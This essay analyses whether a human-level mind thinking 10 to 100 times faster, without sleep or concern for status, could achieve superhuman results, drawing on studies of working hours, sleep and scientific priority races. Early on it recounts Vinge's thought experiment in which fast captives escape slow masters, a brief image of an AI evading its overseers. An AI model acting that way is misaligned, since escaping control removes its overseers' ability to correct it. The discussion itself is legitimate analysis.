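# What a human-level thinker could achieve at 10 to 100 times the speed, without sleep or concern for status

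## The claim and the thinker it describes

Speed superintelligence is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a mind that can do what a human mind can do, but much faster. Such a mind would take more steps of thought in a day than a person does, though no single step would be cleverer. If it ran on a computer, it might also need no sleep or meals. Some writers hold that this alone would make it superhuman.

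In *Technological Singularity* (1993), the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who thought a million times more slowly than they did. He argued that the captives would find a way out, given some years of their own time. He called this advantage "weak superhumanity" and distinguished it from a strong kind that would require more than faster thinking. A more recent version appears in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It claims that the laws of physics permit geniuses who think tens of thousands of times faster than people and never sleep or eat. Some versions add that the thinker would not care about its standing among its peers, and so would spend no effort on it. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a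 more modest range, expecting AI that runs at 10 to 100 times human speed.

Bostrom distinguishes speed from two other ways a mind could exceed a human one, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) collects his definitions. A collective superintelligence is a system of many smaller intellects whose joint performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any existing cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". The paper points out that a machine whose hardware is limited to human speed could still be a quality superintelligence. The thinker in this report is much faster than a human but has no advantage in quality.

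The three forms also suit different tasks. *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's reading guide to Bostrom's book, gives the example of looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times the speed would find it in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel would find it only a bit sooner than one person would.

### The argument and its first premise

Set out in order, the argument has three premises and a conclusion:

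1. Human-level thought is possible in a medium other than a living brain.
2. Such a medium could run that thought faster than a brain does, and without sleep, food or the other upkeep of a body.
3. With enough additional human-level thought per year, a thinker would reach results that no human could match.
4. So superhuman achievement requires no new kind of mental ability.

The usual argument for premise 1 relies on emulation, a computer simulation of a particular brain that is detailed enough to think as that brain would. In an earlier essay also titled *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) describes how technicians would slice a brain, scan the slices, map the neurons and their connections in three dimensions, and run the map on a large computer with a model of how each basic element behaves.

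The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), reasons that the brain is a machine, that people will eventually be able to emulate it, and that the emulation would be a human-level artificial intelligence. He also lists opponents of this view. J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose hold that human thought can do things no computer can. John Searle and Ned Block would grant that a machine might copy a person's behaviour, but deny that it would therefore have a mind. Chalmers answers Searle and Block by measuring intelligence through behaviour alone. That seems enough for the question of achievement, because a proof can be correct whether or not whatever found it was conscious.

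The objection from Lucas and Penrose is harder to dismiss. Chalmers replies that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so engineers might build another of the same kind. This reply preserves premise 1 but somewhat weakens premise 2. If thought depends on processes that no digital computer can carry out, we cannot use the speed of digital computers to estimate how fast an artificial thinker would run. Chalmers finds little evidence that something non-mechanical drives the brain, though he does not consider the matter settled.

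A second route is for engineers to train an AI system rather than copy one from a brain. This requires a record of human-level performance but no theory of the brain.

### Why processor speed is not speed of thought

The usual argument for premise 2 compares the speed of neurons with that of computer hardware. *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, a passage from Bostrom's book reprinted by the research group AI Impacts, compares neurons, which fire at most about 200 times a second, with a microprocessor that runs at about 2 billion cycles a second, ten million times as fast. Signals travel along nerve fibres at 120 metres a second or less, while light travels between electronic components at 300 million metres a second. Bostrom adds that because neurons are so slow, anything the brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred operations in sequence,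 so the brain gets its power from doing an enormous number of things at once.

Nobody has shown that one tick of a processor does the work of one firing of a neuron, so we can't work out how fast an AI could think from hardware speed alone. Some writers do so anyway. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), for example, argues from the speed gap between microprocessors and neurons that AIs could think a million times faster than people, "all else being equal".

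If Anyone Builds It estimates that even if a transistor had to switch a thousand times in a row to do the work of one neural spike, a digital mind could still think 10,000 times faster than a person. If it takes *n* switchings in a row to replace one spike, the advantage is ten million divided by *n*. A speed of 100 times then corresponds to an *n* of 100,000, and a speed of 10 times to an *n* of a million, so a thousand could be much too low and the calculation would still allow these speeds. Yudkowsky and Soares present the figure of 10,000 on their site as a point about what physics allows, not as a prediction, and they concede that scientists don't agree on how many transistors it would take to simulate a neuron's "decision" to fire. The calculation also assumes hardware in which every neuron has its own circuitry and all the circuitry works at the same time.

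Existing AI chips do not work like that. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, an online post with figures from about 2024, follows the delays through one widely used chip, Nvidia's A100:

- The clock ticks about once every nanosecond, but merely reading from the chip's nearest store of memory takes about 30 ticks.
- A matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a language model, takes at least 4.5 microseconds, and about 100 microseconds if it is to make good use of the chip.
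- A typical large model has around 100 layers, with at least two such multiplications in each, and every one has to wait for the one before.

Two hundred multiplications at 100 microseconds each take 20 milliseconds per token (a word or piece of a word), which gives 50 tokens a second. The chip can serve many users in those 20 milliseconds, but it cannot begin the next token of any one answer until it has finished the previous token.

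Twenty milliseconds is about 20 million ticks of the clock, so the whole ten-million-fold advantage is gone by the time the model produces a word. Such a model could still think faster than a brain, because a word is a much larger piece of thought than a spike, and newer chips are faster. But the number of dependent steps between a tick and a finished thought can vary enormously, so clock rate alone doesn't determine the speed of thought, which has to be measured directly.

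### What a given speed would mean

Bostrom's best-known illustration uses a speed of 10,000 times. In a passage that the blogger Milan quotes in *On the potential of superfast minds*, an emulation at that speed reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it does a thousand years of intellectual work in one working day. These examples are easy to rescale. Take ten hours for the book, five years for the thesis and forty years for a career:

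| Human time | At 10 times | At 100 times | At 10,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A book (10 hours) | 1 hour | 6 minutes | 4 seconds |
| A thesis (5 years) | 6 months | 18 days | 4.4 hours |
| A career (40 years) | 4 years | 5 months | 35 hours |
| A thousand years | 100 years | 10 years | 5 weeks |

Calendar time is time as the outside world measures it, and subjective time is time as the fast thinker experiences it. At 100 times human speed, one calendar day is 100 subjective days. An AI system may experience nothing, so its subjective time means the time a person would have needed to do the same thinking.

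The world would seem slow to the fast thinker. Bostrom imagines a friend's teacup drifting towards the carpet for several hours at 10,000 times speed, though a fall from table height would seem to last only a little over one hour. At 100 times speed, the same fall would seem to last about 40 seconds. Longer delays matter more for work. If a colleague answered a message the next morning, a thinker at 100 times speed would experience the wait as more than three months.

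The rescaled figures also show that "no human could match" in premise 3 can mean at least three things. The thinker might finish work sooner than any human could, such as a thesis in 18 days, and the premise is easy to grant in that sense. It might also finish a piece of work too long for any single career, which would require it to stay productive for longer than any human mind has. Or it might reach results that no human could reach in any amount of time, but premises 1 and 2 don't support that reading.

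Vinge asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of dog life. A human mind is in a better position, since human minds have produced all existing science. But that took many minds over many generations, and people still disagree about whether one mind, even an Einstein sped up a thousandfold, would have better ideas or only more of them.

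What counts as "superhuman" also depends on who defines it. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Google DeepMind, defines superintelligence as a system that reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. It adds that the system should do so in perhaps a tenth of the time. Simply adding up the years gives at least 100,000 expert-years of work in about one calendar year. A thinker at 100 times human speed who kept human hours would supply 100. Even with much longer hours it would fall short by a factor of hundreds, so the argument's conclusion has to be about achievements beyond any one person, not beyond whole fields of research.

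### The thinker and the five quantities

To test the argument, we have to hold the thinker's skill and starting knowledge fixed, so that it is faster than a human but not cleverer. Each inference, guess and judgement it makes is only as good as an able human professional's. On the first day, it knows what its human rival knows and has the same literature to read.

The thinker keeps learning, as a person would. After one calendar year at 100 times speed, it has a century of experience, which no human rival can have. That advantage fairly counts as a result of speed. Vinge doubted that a mind of constant capacity could keep learning forever. He thought it would resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. At 100 times speed, a few thousand years of thinking take several decades of calendar time, so his worry does not apply to a project of a year or two, though it might well apply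 to a faster thinker.

The claim excludes self-improvement, because a thinker that could redesign itself would soon no longer be the thinker the claim describes. Chalmers describes a "speed explosion" in which machines design their own processors. If speed doubles every two subjective years, the doublings take two calendar years, then one, then six months, and the total approaches four years. That argument is about building better machines. The claim excludes better design by others for the same reason. Digital minds have further advantages, such as larger working memories and the ability to copy themselves, but these belong to quality or collective superintelligence. Bostrom wrote in his 2009 essay that better architectures and learning algorithms may matter even more than processing power, so an estimate confined to speed may leave out the larger part of what machines could do.

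An emulation fits this description more closely than an AI system does. Chalmers notes that, beyond a certain point, emulating a brain better does not make it more intelligent. AI systems have uneven abilities, and Genewein and colleagues expect the first system at the median human level to be superhuman at many tasks already, so human skill at every step is a simplifying assumption for such a system. But a faithful copy of an ambitious and easily tired person would also be ambitious and easily tired. Removing the need for sleep and the concern for status would require some editing of the copy, and the argument has to assume that the editing leaves the person's skill intact.

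A more basic doubt is whether speed and intelligence can be separated at all. Chalmers assumes they are independent, so a mind that only becomes faster does not become more intelligent. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter is less sure. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), he asks whether a program is more intelligent than another if it gives the same responses sooner. He finds no clear boundary between speed and intelligence, and he thinks speeding up an agent leads to more intelligent decisions. A faster thinker may look cleverer to an observer who sees only what is ready by a deadline. Holding skill per step fixed does not settle whether the faster mind should be called more intelligent, but it makes clear that only its speed has changed.

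Five quantities turn the argument into an estimate. The hours factor, *h*, is the number of hours the thinker works in a year divided by the number a human professional works. The motive factor, *m*, is how many times more useful work an hour yields without status motives, and it can be below 1 if those motives did some good. The speed factor, *s*, is how many times more thinking the thinker does in a working hour than a human does. Their product is the thinking gain, *k* = *h* × *m* × *s*, or how many times more thinking gets done per calendar year. The thinking share, *p*, is the fraction of a project's calendar time that shrinks when thinking gets faster.

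The 18-day estimate for a thesis uses only one of these. It sets *s* at 100 and leaves *h* and *m* at 1, so the student still sleeps and takes weekends, only a hundred times faster. It also sets *p* at 1, which assumes that nothing in five years of doctoral work has to wait for the outside world. That may be nearly right for a thesis in pure mathematics, but a student whose thesis depends on two seasons of crop trials will wait two years for the harvests, however fast they think.

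## Counting the hours gained without sleep, meals and leisure

The hours factor, *h*, is largest if the thinker never stops. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Carl Shulman on the economy and national security after AGI*, the researcher Carl Shulman values the labour of an AI system that does skilled work on hardware as efficient as a brain. It does not sleep or take time off, so it works all 8,760 hours of the year, which he describes as "100% employment". At $100 an hour, that work is worth $876,000. A professional who works 40 hours a week for 50 weeks works 2,000 hours a year, so *h* is 8,760 divided by 2,000, or about 4.4.

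Many researchers work longer than that. In Times Higher Education's *Should you be working 100 hours a week?*, an academic remembers cramming in ten hours a day from Monday to Friday and ten more over the weekend, on a salary for about 40. That is one person's recollection and may not be typical, but a fast thinker would have to compete with people like this. A 60-hour week for 50 weeks makes 3,000 hours and brings *h* down to 2.9, close to the factor of 3 that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt uses for round-the-clock work. The thinker's own schedule matters just as much:

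| Thinker's schedule | Hours a year | *h* against 2,000 hours | *h* against 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never stops | 8,760 | 4.4 | 2.9 |
| Sleeps 8 hours a day, works the other 16 | 5,840 | 2.9 | 1.9 |
| Works 12 hours a day, every day | 4,380 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

Shulman also mentions the years that people spend in education and retirement. Someone who lives 80 years and works for 40 of them, at 2,000 hours a year, works 80,000 hours, or 1,000 for each year of life. A machine that never stops works 8.8 times as many. This comparison suits Shulman's purpose, which is to estimate how much skilled labour an economy could get from a given amount of energy. For a contest over a single project, it would overstate the machine's advantage, because the thinker and its human rival are both already trained when the project starts, and the most we can claim is a factor of 4.4.

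No improvement to the thinker can raise that figure, since a year has only 8,760 hours. The speed factor, *s*, can go much higher. The thesis that needs five years, or 10,000 working hours, would take about 14 months for a thinker that worked nonstop at human speed. A thinker that kept human hours but ran at 100 times the speed would need 18 days, and one with both advantages would need 100 hours, or just over four days. The case for superhuman achievement must therefore rest mostly on speed.

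### Whether the extra hours are as good as the first

If we multiply by *h*, we assume that the hundredth hour of a week is worth as much as the first, which is false for people. Some of the most detailed evidence comes from British munitions factories in the First World War, where weeks of 70 to 90 hours became common after the government suspended its limits on working hours. An official committee sent investigators into the factories to study how the long weeks affected health and output.

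The economist John Pencavel (2014), in *The Productivity of Working Hours*, went back to their records. His main data are 122 weekly observations on four groups in one large factory: about 100 women on moderately heavy work, 40 women on light work, 56 men on heavy work and 15 youths on light work. Their working weeks ranged from 24 to 72.5 hours. The factories paid most munitions workers by the piece, so they kept careful counts of what the workers produced. The workers did not know that researchers would study the figures.

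Below 49 hours a week, output rose in proportion to hours. Above that, each further hour added less, and output peaked at about 63 hours. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour one. Weeks without a rest day produced about ten percent less than other weeks of the same length. Pencavel estimates that six days of eight hours yielded slightly more than seven days of ten.

On his fitted curve, the value of an extra hour of work falls in a straight line from full value at 49 hours a week to nothing at 63. Those 14 hours together add as much as seven ordinary ones, so the best possible week is worth 56 ordinary hours, or 1.4 times a 40-hour week. An emulation that tired as a munitions worker did could never exceed 1.4, however many hours it worked. Any gain beyond that, up to 4.4, depends on eliminating fatigue. The curve also puts a human's 60-hour week at just under 56 ordinary hours,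 which raises *h* against the 60-hour researcher from 2.9 to 3.1.

Other evidence suggests a milder effect. Pencavel also examined hourly records of women who cut shell forgings and worked ten and a half hours a shift. He fitted four equations to the records. In two of them, hourly output rose for the first few hours and then fell, and in the other two it fell throughout the shift. None of the equations showed an extra hour reducing the day's total. The women alternated weekly between days and nights and did slightly better at night, so night work did no harm in itself. The soon.works research summary *Does an extra hour of work produce an extra hour of output?* presents Pencavel's results alongside a call-centre study by Collewet and Sauermann (2017), which found that one percent more hours in a day went with about 0.9 percent more calls, with no threshold. Neither study assigned hours at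 random, so other differences between long and short weeks could explain part of either result.

The munitions records may also understate fatigue because, as Pencavel notes, workers whom long hours had made ill were absent and so dropped out of the data. In a later paper, *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours* (2016), he argues that a long week leaves too little time to recover, which harms work in the following weeks.

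Mental work is quite different from turning shells and may well have a different threshold. The records also stop at 72.5 hours a week, whereas a thinker that never stopped would work 168. We therefore can't use this curve to predict its performance. But anyone who claims the full 4.4 has to explain why the thinker would not tire, and its lack of muscles is only part of the explanation.

### What a mind might lose by not sleeping

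Sleep may do more than relieve tiredness. Schönauer, Brodt and colleagues (2018), in *Sleep Does Not Promote Solving Classical Insight Problems and Magic Tricks*, treat it as established that sleep stabilises new memories. It is much less clear whether sleep also helps people have new ideas.

The best-known evidence that sleep aids insight comes from *Sleep inspires insight* (2004). Ullrich Wagner and colleagues gave people a task at which they could improve slowly through practice, or suddenly if they noticed a hidden rule. In a review of this work, *Insights into sleep's role for insight* (2013), Verleger, Rose and colleagues report that about 20 percent of people find the rule without sleep and that a night's sleep tripled the number.

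*Sleep onset is a creative sweet spot* (Lacaux et al., 2021) found a similar effect after a short nap. Of the people who reached only the lightest stage of sleep, 83 percent discovered the rule, compared with 30 percent of those who stayed awake and 14 percent of those who slept more deeply.

Löwe, Petzka and colleagues (2025), in *N2 sleep promotes the occurrence of ‘aha’ moments*, tried to reproduce this with a different task and registered their predictions beforehand. Ninety people judged clouds of moving dots. Partway through, the colour of the dots began to predict the correct answer, though nobody told the participants. They then had 20 minutes to nap in an armchair, holding a plastic cup that would probably fall and wake them if they slept too deeply. The researchers could use the data of 68 people:

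| State reached during the nap | Participants | Share who discovered the colour rule |
|---|---|---|
| Awake | 18 | 56% |
| Lightest sleep (N1) | 22 | 64% |
| Deeper sleep (N2) | 28 | 86% |

The lightest sleep gave no significant advantage over staying awake, so the earlier finding did not replicate. The deeper sleepers did best, although deeper sleepers had done worst in the earlier experiment. I would not put much weight on that reversal yet, because Löwe and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and the groups were small and depended on who happened to fall asleep.

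Schönauer and colleagues asked 77 people to solve problems that require a new way of looking at the question, such as working out how ten magic tricks were done and joining nine dots with four straight lines. Some participants slept for up to three hours between their first and second attempts, some stayed awake, and the rest made both attempts without a gap. Sleep changed neither how many problems people solved nor how often a solution came to them suddenly. The results may be compatible with Wagner's, because noticing a pattern across hundreds of similar trials differs from giving up a mistaken assumption about a single puzzle. Research requires both, but all these experiments used small tasks and lasted about a day, so they are a weak guide to what a mind would lose over months of work without sleep.

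### Which limits would remain without a body

Software has no muscles to rest and needs no meals, so those hours are a clear gain. Memory is a harder case, because any mind that learns has to absorb new material without damaging what it already knows. Löwe and colleagues speculate about a parallel between sleep and regularisation, a technique that shrinks the connection weights of a neural network to keep it from fitting its training examples too closely. Connections in the brain may also weaken overall during sleep, and in the group's earlier simulations regularisation helped to produce sudden, insight-like improvements.

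If they are right, an artificial learner would also need some upkeep of this kind, but it might not have to stop work for a third of the day. Engineers could perhaps run the upkeep on separate hardware or in short pauses. They would have less freedom with an emulation, since sleep is part of what the copied brain does.

The economist Robin Hanson (2016) argues in *The Age of Em* that brains, like other complex adaptive systems, grow inflexible as they accumulate experience, which would limit even a mind that was always rested. He expects emulations to fall behind younger rivals within a few subjective centuries, or a few calendar years at 100 times human speed. A thinker at that speed might finish a project of a year or two before then, but it probably would not still be at its best after a decade of work.

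### Hanson's rested copies

Hanson assumes that engineers will be able to copy a brain long before they can redesign one, so his emulations still get tired. He expects them to be workaholics who put in perhaps 12 hours per subjective day. If they take no days off, *h* is 2.2, half of Shulman's figure.

Hanson also allows for breaks, estimating that mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1 percent a minute and that rest restores 1 percent a minute (quoted in the blog Slate Star Codex's review of the book). An hour of work then lowers performance by 6 percent, which six minutes of rest would restore, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. This hardly changes *h* for an emulation, because the human it is compared with takes the same breaks. A mind that never tired would gain about another tenth in working time.

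Copying offers a way around sleep for emulated minds that still need it. Hanson's emulations make "spurs", copies that start work at the beginning of the day and end or retire by its close. In an example from Slate Star Codex, an emulated surgeon has one good night's sleep, and the hospital saves a copy in that rested state. The copy operates until it begins to tire, finishes the current operation, and is replaced by a new copy of the saved version. In this way, a rested mind could be working nearly every hour of the year.

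Hanson puts the saving in cost at a factor of two or three, but what each spur has learned is lost when it ends. The surgeon can accept this because one operation does not depend on the last, but a mathematician three months into a proof cannot start every morning with the first day's state of mind. Good notes would preserve some of the progress, though reading them would take up part of each shift. For work that builds on itself, the relay adds hours but gives up the long, continuous experience that made the fast thinker interesting.

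An emulation could also run faster when resting than when working. Hanson expects leisure usually to run faster, and Slate Star Codex imagines an emulation that takes a week's holiday in a thousandth of a week. This helps only if work runs below the hardware's top speed. Hardware that can run a holiday at 1,000 times human speed can also run work at that speed, and rest then takes up its full share of the time again.

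### Hours of runtime and hours of work

Some AI systems already work while their users sleep. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's use of agents, which are AI models that use tools and work through a task in many steps with little supervision. It reports that by mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour, or about 25 hours of agent runtime for every eight hours of human work. Before June, agents ran for fewer hours in total than the staff worked.

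The 25 hours is a total for all of a researcher's agents, and some researchers run four or more at once. Four agents that each ran for a little over six hours would give the same total as one that ran all day and night, so the figure alone doesn't justify setting *h* at 3.1. Use also varies widely between researchers. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, while the heaviest tenth used more than $7,000.

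Runtime also doesn't measure output. Jungco (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*, cautions against treating the 3.1 workdays as three additional researchers. To convert runtime into human work, we would need to know how much an agent gets done in an hour and how much of that is useful. If an agent did five hours of human work in each hour of runtime, 25 hours of runtime would produce 125 hours of work. If people then had to discard nine-tenths of it, about 12 hours would remain. OpenAI's figure is consistent with both cases, and the company expects research progress to lag behind such measures.

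OpenAI also found that agents needed human intervention at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. An agent that starts at six in the evening and gets stuck at nine may sit idle until someone arrives at nine the next morning, having used three of its fifteen hours. The thinker in the argument has a professional's skill at every step, so it should need help less often, but it can use the whole night only if it can carry on alone.

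### Counting the nights only once

A quoted speed may already include the longer hours. Suppose a company reports that its system does a professional's year of work in one week, which is 52 times as fast by the calendar. The system did 2,000 hours of human work in 168 hours, so it was about 12 times as fast per hour. It also worked about 4.4 times as many hours per week as the professional, and 12 times 4.4 is roughly 52. Multiplying 52 by 4.4 would count the extra hours twice and give nearly 230.

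A speed measured while the system is running, such as words per second, does not include the extra hours, so we need to multiply it by *h*. Subjective time also needs multiplying by *h*, because it includes nights and weekends. A thinker running at 100 times human speed that worked nonstop for a calendar year would put in as many hours as a professional does in 438 years. If it worked Hanson's 12-hour days, the equivalent would be 219 years.

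## Estimating what concern for status costs and what it contributes

In those totals, the motive factor, *m*, is 1, which assumes that an hour's work is equally useful whether or not the thinker cares who gets the credit. If indifference to status saves effort, *m* is greater than 1.

If status motives waste a share *w* of a professional's working time, recovering all of that time multiplies useful work by 1 / (1 − *w*), which is the highest *m* could be from saved time alone. If the waste is a fifth, the limit is 1.25. For useful work to double, status motives would have to waste half of all working time. A thinker that also chose better questions might exceed this limit, while one that lost its reason to work hard could have an *m* below 1.

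### Priority and the cost of haste

The sociologist Robert Merton argued in 1957 that scientists own their discoveries only in the sense that other people recognise their part in them. Much of that recognition goes to whoever publishes first, which scientists call having priority. Recognition also brings grants and promotion, so even a scientist with no vanity has reason to want it. Merton later collected 264 cases in which more than one person made the same discovery.

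Scientists have to publish to get credit for being first, which makes their results available to everyone. But until they publish, they have a reason to keep their work secret, and once one of them does, the runner-up has spent months on something already known. Fear of coming second may also make people work too fast.

*Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) measured this last effect using the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and other large molecules. Each structure has objective quality scores, such as how fine a detail the X-ray data resolve and how well the model fits data that the scientist had set aside. Hill and Stein took 20,434 structures, each the first of its kind in the archive. They estimated how important each would have looked in advance by predicting its citations from facts biologists already knew, such as the organism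 and the number of earlier papers on the protein.

They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of this ranking with structures at the 10th. Teams raced each other on about 6 percent of the less important structures, and the share was nearly four percentage points higher for the important ones. Scientists typically finished a structure 1.8 years after collecting the data, and they finished the important ones about two and a half months sooner than the less important ones. The quality of the important structures was 0.7 standard deviations lower.

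Hill and Stein tested whether structures of important proteins are of lower quality because those proteins are harder to work out. Adjusting for the size of the molecule, which predicts difficulty well, shrank the quality gap by only a tenth. They also found broadly the same pattern within the work of individual lead scientists. Their best check uses structural-genomics groups, which are publicly funded to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. These groups have less reason to race, and only 19 percent of their structures appear in a published paper, compared with 83 percent of other scientists' structures. The groups spent slightly longer on important proteins, whereas other scientists spent less time on them, and the quality of the groups' structures fell less steeply as importance rose. If competition explains the difference between the two kinds of team, it shortens work on an important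 structure by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations.

Of the groups in these studies, this one is the closest to a thinker with no concern for status. The comparison is imperfect because its teams were larger, they worked on smaller proteins, and their members still had careers to consider. Hill and Stein consider 0.4 a cautious estimate, partly because these scientists may also care about being first.

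A survey experiment avoids some of these problems. Hill and Stein asked 309 structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. They told a random group that a rival was very probably doing the same work, and the rest that probably nobody was. The first group expected to finish in 11 months and the second in 17. The first group planned only 3.4 percent fewer quality checks on average, and 5 to 10 percent fewer of the most substantial ones, such as repeating the main experiment. A larger survey of other sciences mostly gave results in the same direction. However, these scientists were predicting their own behaviour, and may not have admitted that they would skip a check.

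Rushed work is expensive if someone has to redo it. Improving a protein structure usually requires a new crystal and a new experiment, and typically costs $120,000. Hill and Stein calculate that scientists have spent between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971 on improving structures that were poor because scientists had raced one another. At the same price, all 128,876 structures that scientists had solved with X-rays and deposited by 2018 would have cost about $15.5 billion. The repeated work would have taken 15 to 43 percent of that total, so without it the same money would have gone 1.2 to 1.7 times as far.

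That is only a rough guide to *m*, because it assumes that every structure costs the same, counts money instead of hours of thought, and describes a science in which nobody races. Structural biology also seems to be an extreme case. In the survey, a project's importance had a stronger effect on how much competition scientists expected in that field than in any other.

Scientists hurry partly because they overestimate the harm of losing a race. They expected a project that lost to receive 59 percent fewer citations, according to Kellogg Insight (2025), a publication of Northwestern University's business school. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) found that the actual loss was 21 percent in races from the same archive. An earlier draft (Hill and Stein, 2023) reported that losing made a team just 2.6 percent less likely to publish at all. An ambitious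 scientist who knew these figures would have less reason to hurry, so a thinker could avoid some of the waste without giving up ambition.

### Fields that outsiders avoid

Status can also affect which questions people choose. The physicist Max Planck thought a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) tested a version of this idea using the deaths of 452 eminent life scientists who were still active in research when they died between 1975 and 2003. Half of them died at 61 or younger.

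An algorithm that compares the content of articles, without using citations or co-authorship, identified the small fields around each scientist's recent papers. Azoulay and colleagues compared these fields with similar ones whose leading scientists had not died. After a death, the output of the scientist's former collaborators fell by 20.7 percent relative to the comparison fields. The output of everyone else rose by 8.6 percent, and most of the increase came from people who had done little or no work in the field before. The increase was greatest among the articles that later received the most citations:

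| Citation rank among articles of the same year | Change in articles by non-collaborators |
|---|---|
| Bottom quarter | −3% |
| Second quarter | +1% |
| Third quarter | +3% |
| 75th to 95th percentile | +13% |
| 95th to 99th percentile | +26% |
| Top 1 percent | +38% |

The changes in the first three rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The newcomers worked on the field's main questions, but they drew on more recent research and tended not to cite the dead scientist's work.

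The eminent scientists do not seem to have kept others out deliberately. In the five years before their deaths, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and another three edited journals. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that outsiders were reluctant to challenge a leading figure. A thinker that did not mind losing an argument in public would be less reluctant. But some outsiders may have stayed away for reasons unrelated to status, such as a correct belief that the leader was far ahead of them.

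This study is better evidence about the direction of research than about its quantity. The newcomers did not publish more in total, because their new articles replaced work they would have done elsewhere. If the replaced work was nearly as good, science gained little from the change. In a working-paper version, Azoulay and colleagues judged that star scientists keep their position "a bit too long", but in the published article they add that the stars' net contribution to society is probably positive. The study also does not show that the stars themselves clung to old theories. Azoulay and colleagues note that earlier research found little support for the idea that established scientists accept revolutionary ideas more slowly than novices do.

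For an estimate of *m*, this means fear of eminent people probably keeps some good work from being done. The amount is uncertain, and the 38 percent figure does not measure it, because the figure describes a small group of articles in particular fields and leaves out what the newcomers gave up.

### What would be lost with the motive

People who compete for a prize usually work hard for it. If the prize no longer attracts them, they may do less or do something else. *Prizes and Productivity* (Borjas and Doran, 2015) compared winners of the Fields Medal, the top prize in mathematics, with similarly brilliant contenders. Both groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the winners published less.

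One explanation is that the hope of a medal had kept the winners working, in which case a thinker indifferent to status would have an *m* below 1. But the winners also began to study unfamiliar topics, which delays papers. Perhaps security let them take risks that ambitious contenders could not, in which case the number of papers understates the value of their work. Fame also brings invitations and duties that leave less time for mathematics. The comparison can't separate these explanations. A medal also satisfies the desire for recognition without removing it, and a winner still has a reputation to protect.

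People who care about status also learn what others find useful. Hill and Stein found that scientists put somewhat larger teams on the proteins likely to attract the most citations, many of which matter for medicine. A thinker can use this information without wanting the citations, since the facts behind Hill and Stein's forecast, such as how many papers already discussed a protein, are public. But the forecast explained only about 18 percent of the variation in citation rank, and an experienced scientist may have learned to sense the rest through years of wanting colleagues' approval.

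The structural-genomics groups took their direction from funders who wanted broad coverage, so they worked on little-studied proteins. They deposited nearly 15,000 structures, which made later ones easier to solve. Many of their structures interested few other scientists at the time, and anyone judging by citations would have thought the effort poorly aimed. Whether it was depends on how much the later work was worth. Their example suggests that people can work productively with less concern for priority if an institution gives them a clear purpose. It is weak evidence about a mind that has no purpose of its own and is given none.

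Rivals also check each other's work. In the protein archive, later attempts at the same structures eventually closed about three-quarters of the gap between the rushed versions and the quality Hill and Stein would have expected without racing. The desire to improve on someone else's result may have helped correct errors that competition had helped create. A thinker without rivals would need another way to find its mistakes and a motive to look for them.

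### What one indifferent thinker can escape

The 1.2 to 1.7 calculated for structural biology would require the whole field to stop racing. The claim concerns one thinker that lacks the motive while everyone around it keeps it. Some waste would then end and some would continue:

| Kind of waste | What ends for the indifferent thinker | What continues around it |
|---|---|---|
| Haste | It takes as much care as the work needs | It has to build on results that others rushed |
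| Duplicated work | It can leave a problem to a rival who is ahead | It cannot see rivals' unpublished progress |
| Secrecy | It can share early results and failures | Others withhold theirs until they publish |
| Defence of old positions | It can drop its own theory without embarrassment | Reviewers may still defend theirs |
| Avoidance of risky questions | It does not mind a public failure | Funders may still favour established insiders |

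The right-hand column matters most when the thinker depends on other people. About 35 percent of the structures from ordinary university and company laboratories fall short of a proposed standard of resolution for drug design, and about 45 percent miss a standard for how well the model fits the data. A thinker using these structures to design a drug would inherit their defects, however careful it was. Access to money can also depend on other people's loyalties. In the study by Azoulay and colleagues, when one of the most eminent scientists died, outsiders' output rose by 14 percent if few of the scientist's collaborators had served on grant panels. It did not measurably rise if more of them had, although that estimate is imprecise.

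Even a thinker who doesn't care about status can be affected by an employer who does. A laboratory that needs to publish first to win its next grant will want quick results, and it may order the thinker to rush. A mathematician who needs no equipment or permission can avoid far more of this pressure than someone who runs clinical trials.

Some of the gain from lacking concern for status also overlaps with the gain from speed. Scientists rush because someone else might finish first. A thinker at 100 times human speed would rarely lose a contest of pure reasoning to a person, so it would have little reason to rush even if it were vain. For such work, adding the whole saving from not racing to the gain from speed would count some of the benefit twice. Counting the saving separately is easier to justify when the thinker is only a little faster than its rivals, or when many thinkers of the same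 speed compete.

### Whether AI systems lack the motive

Unlike an emulation, which would inherit a person's ambition, an AI system has no career and no childhood need for approval. Its training can still produce distortions that resemble the effects of status, because developers train many AI systems on people's ratings of their answers and on automatic scores, such as whether a program passes its tests.

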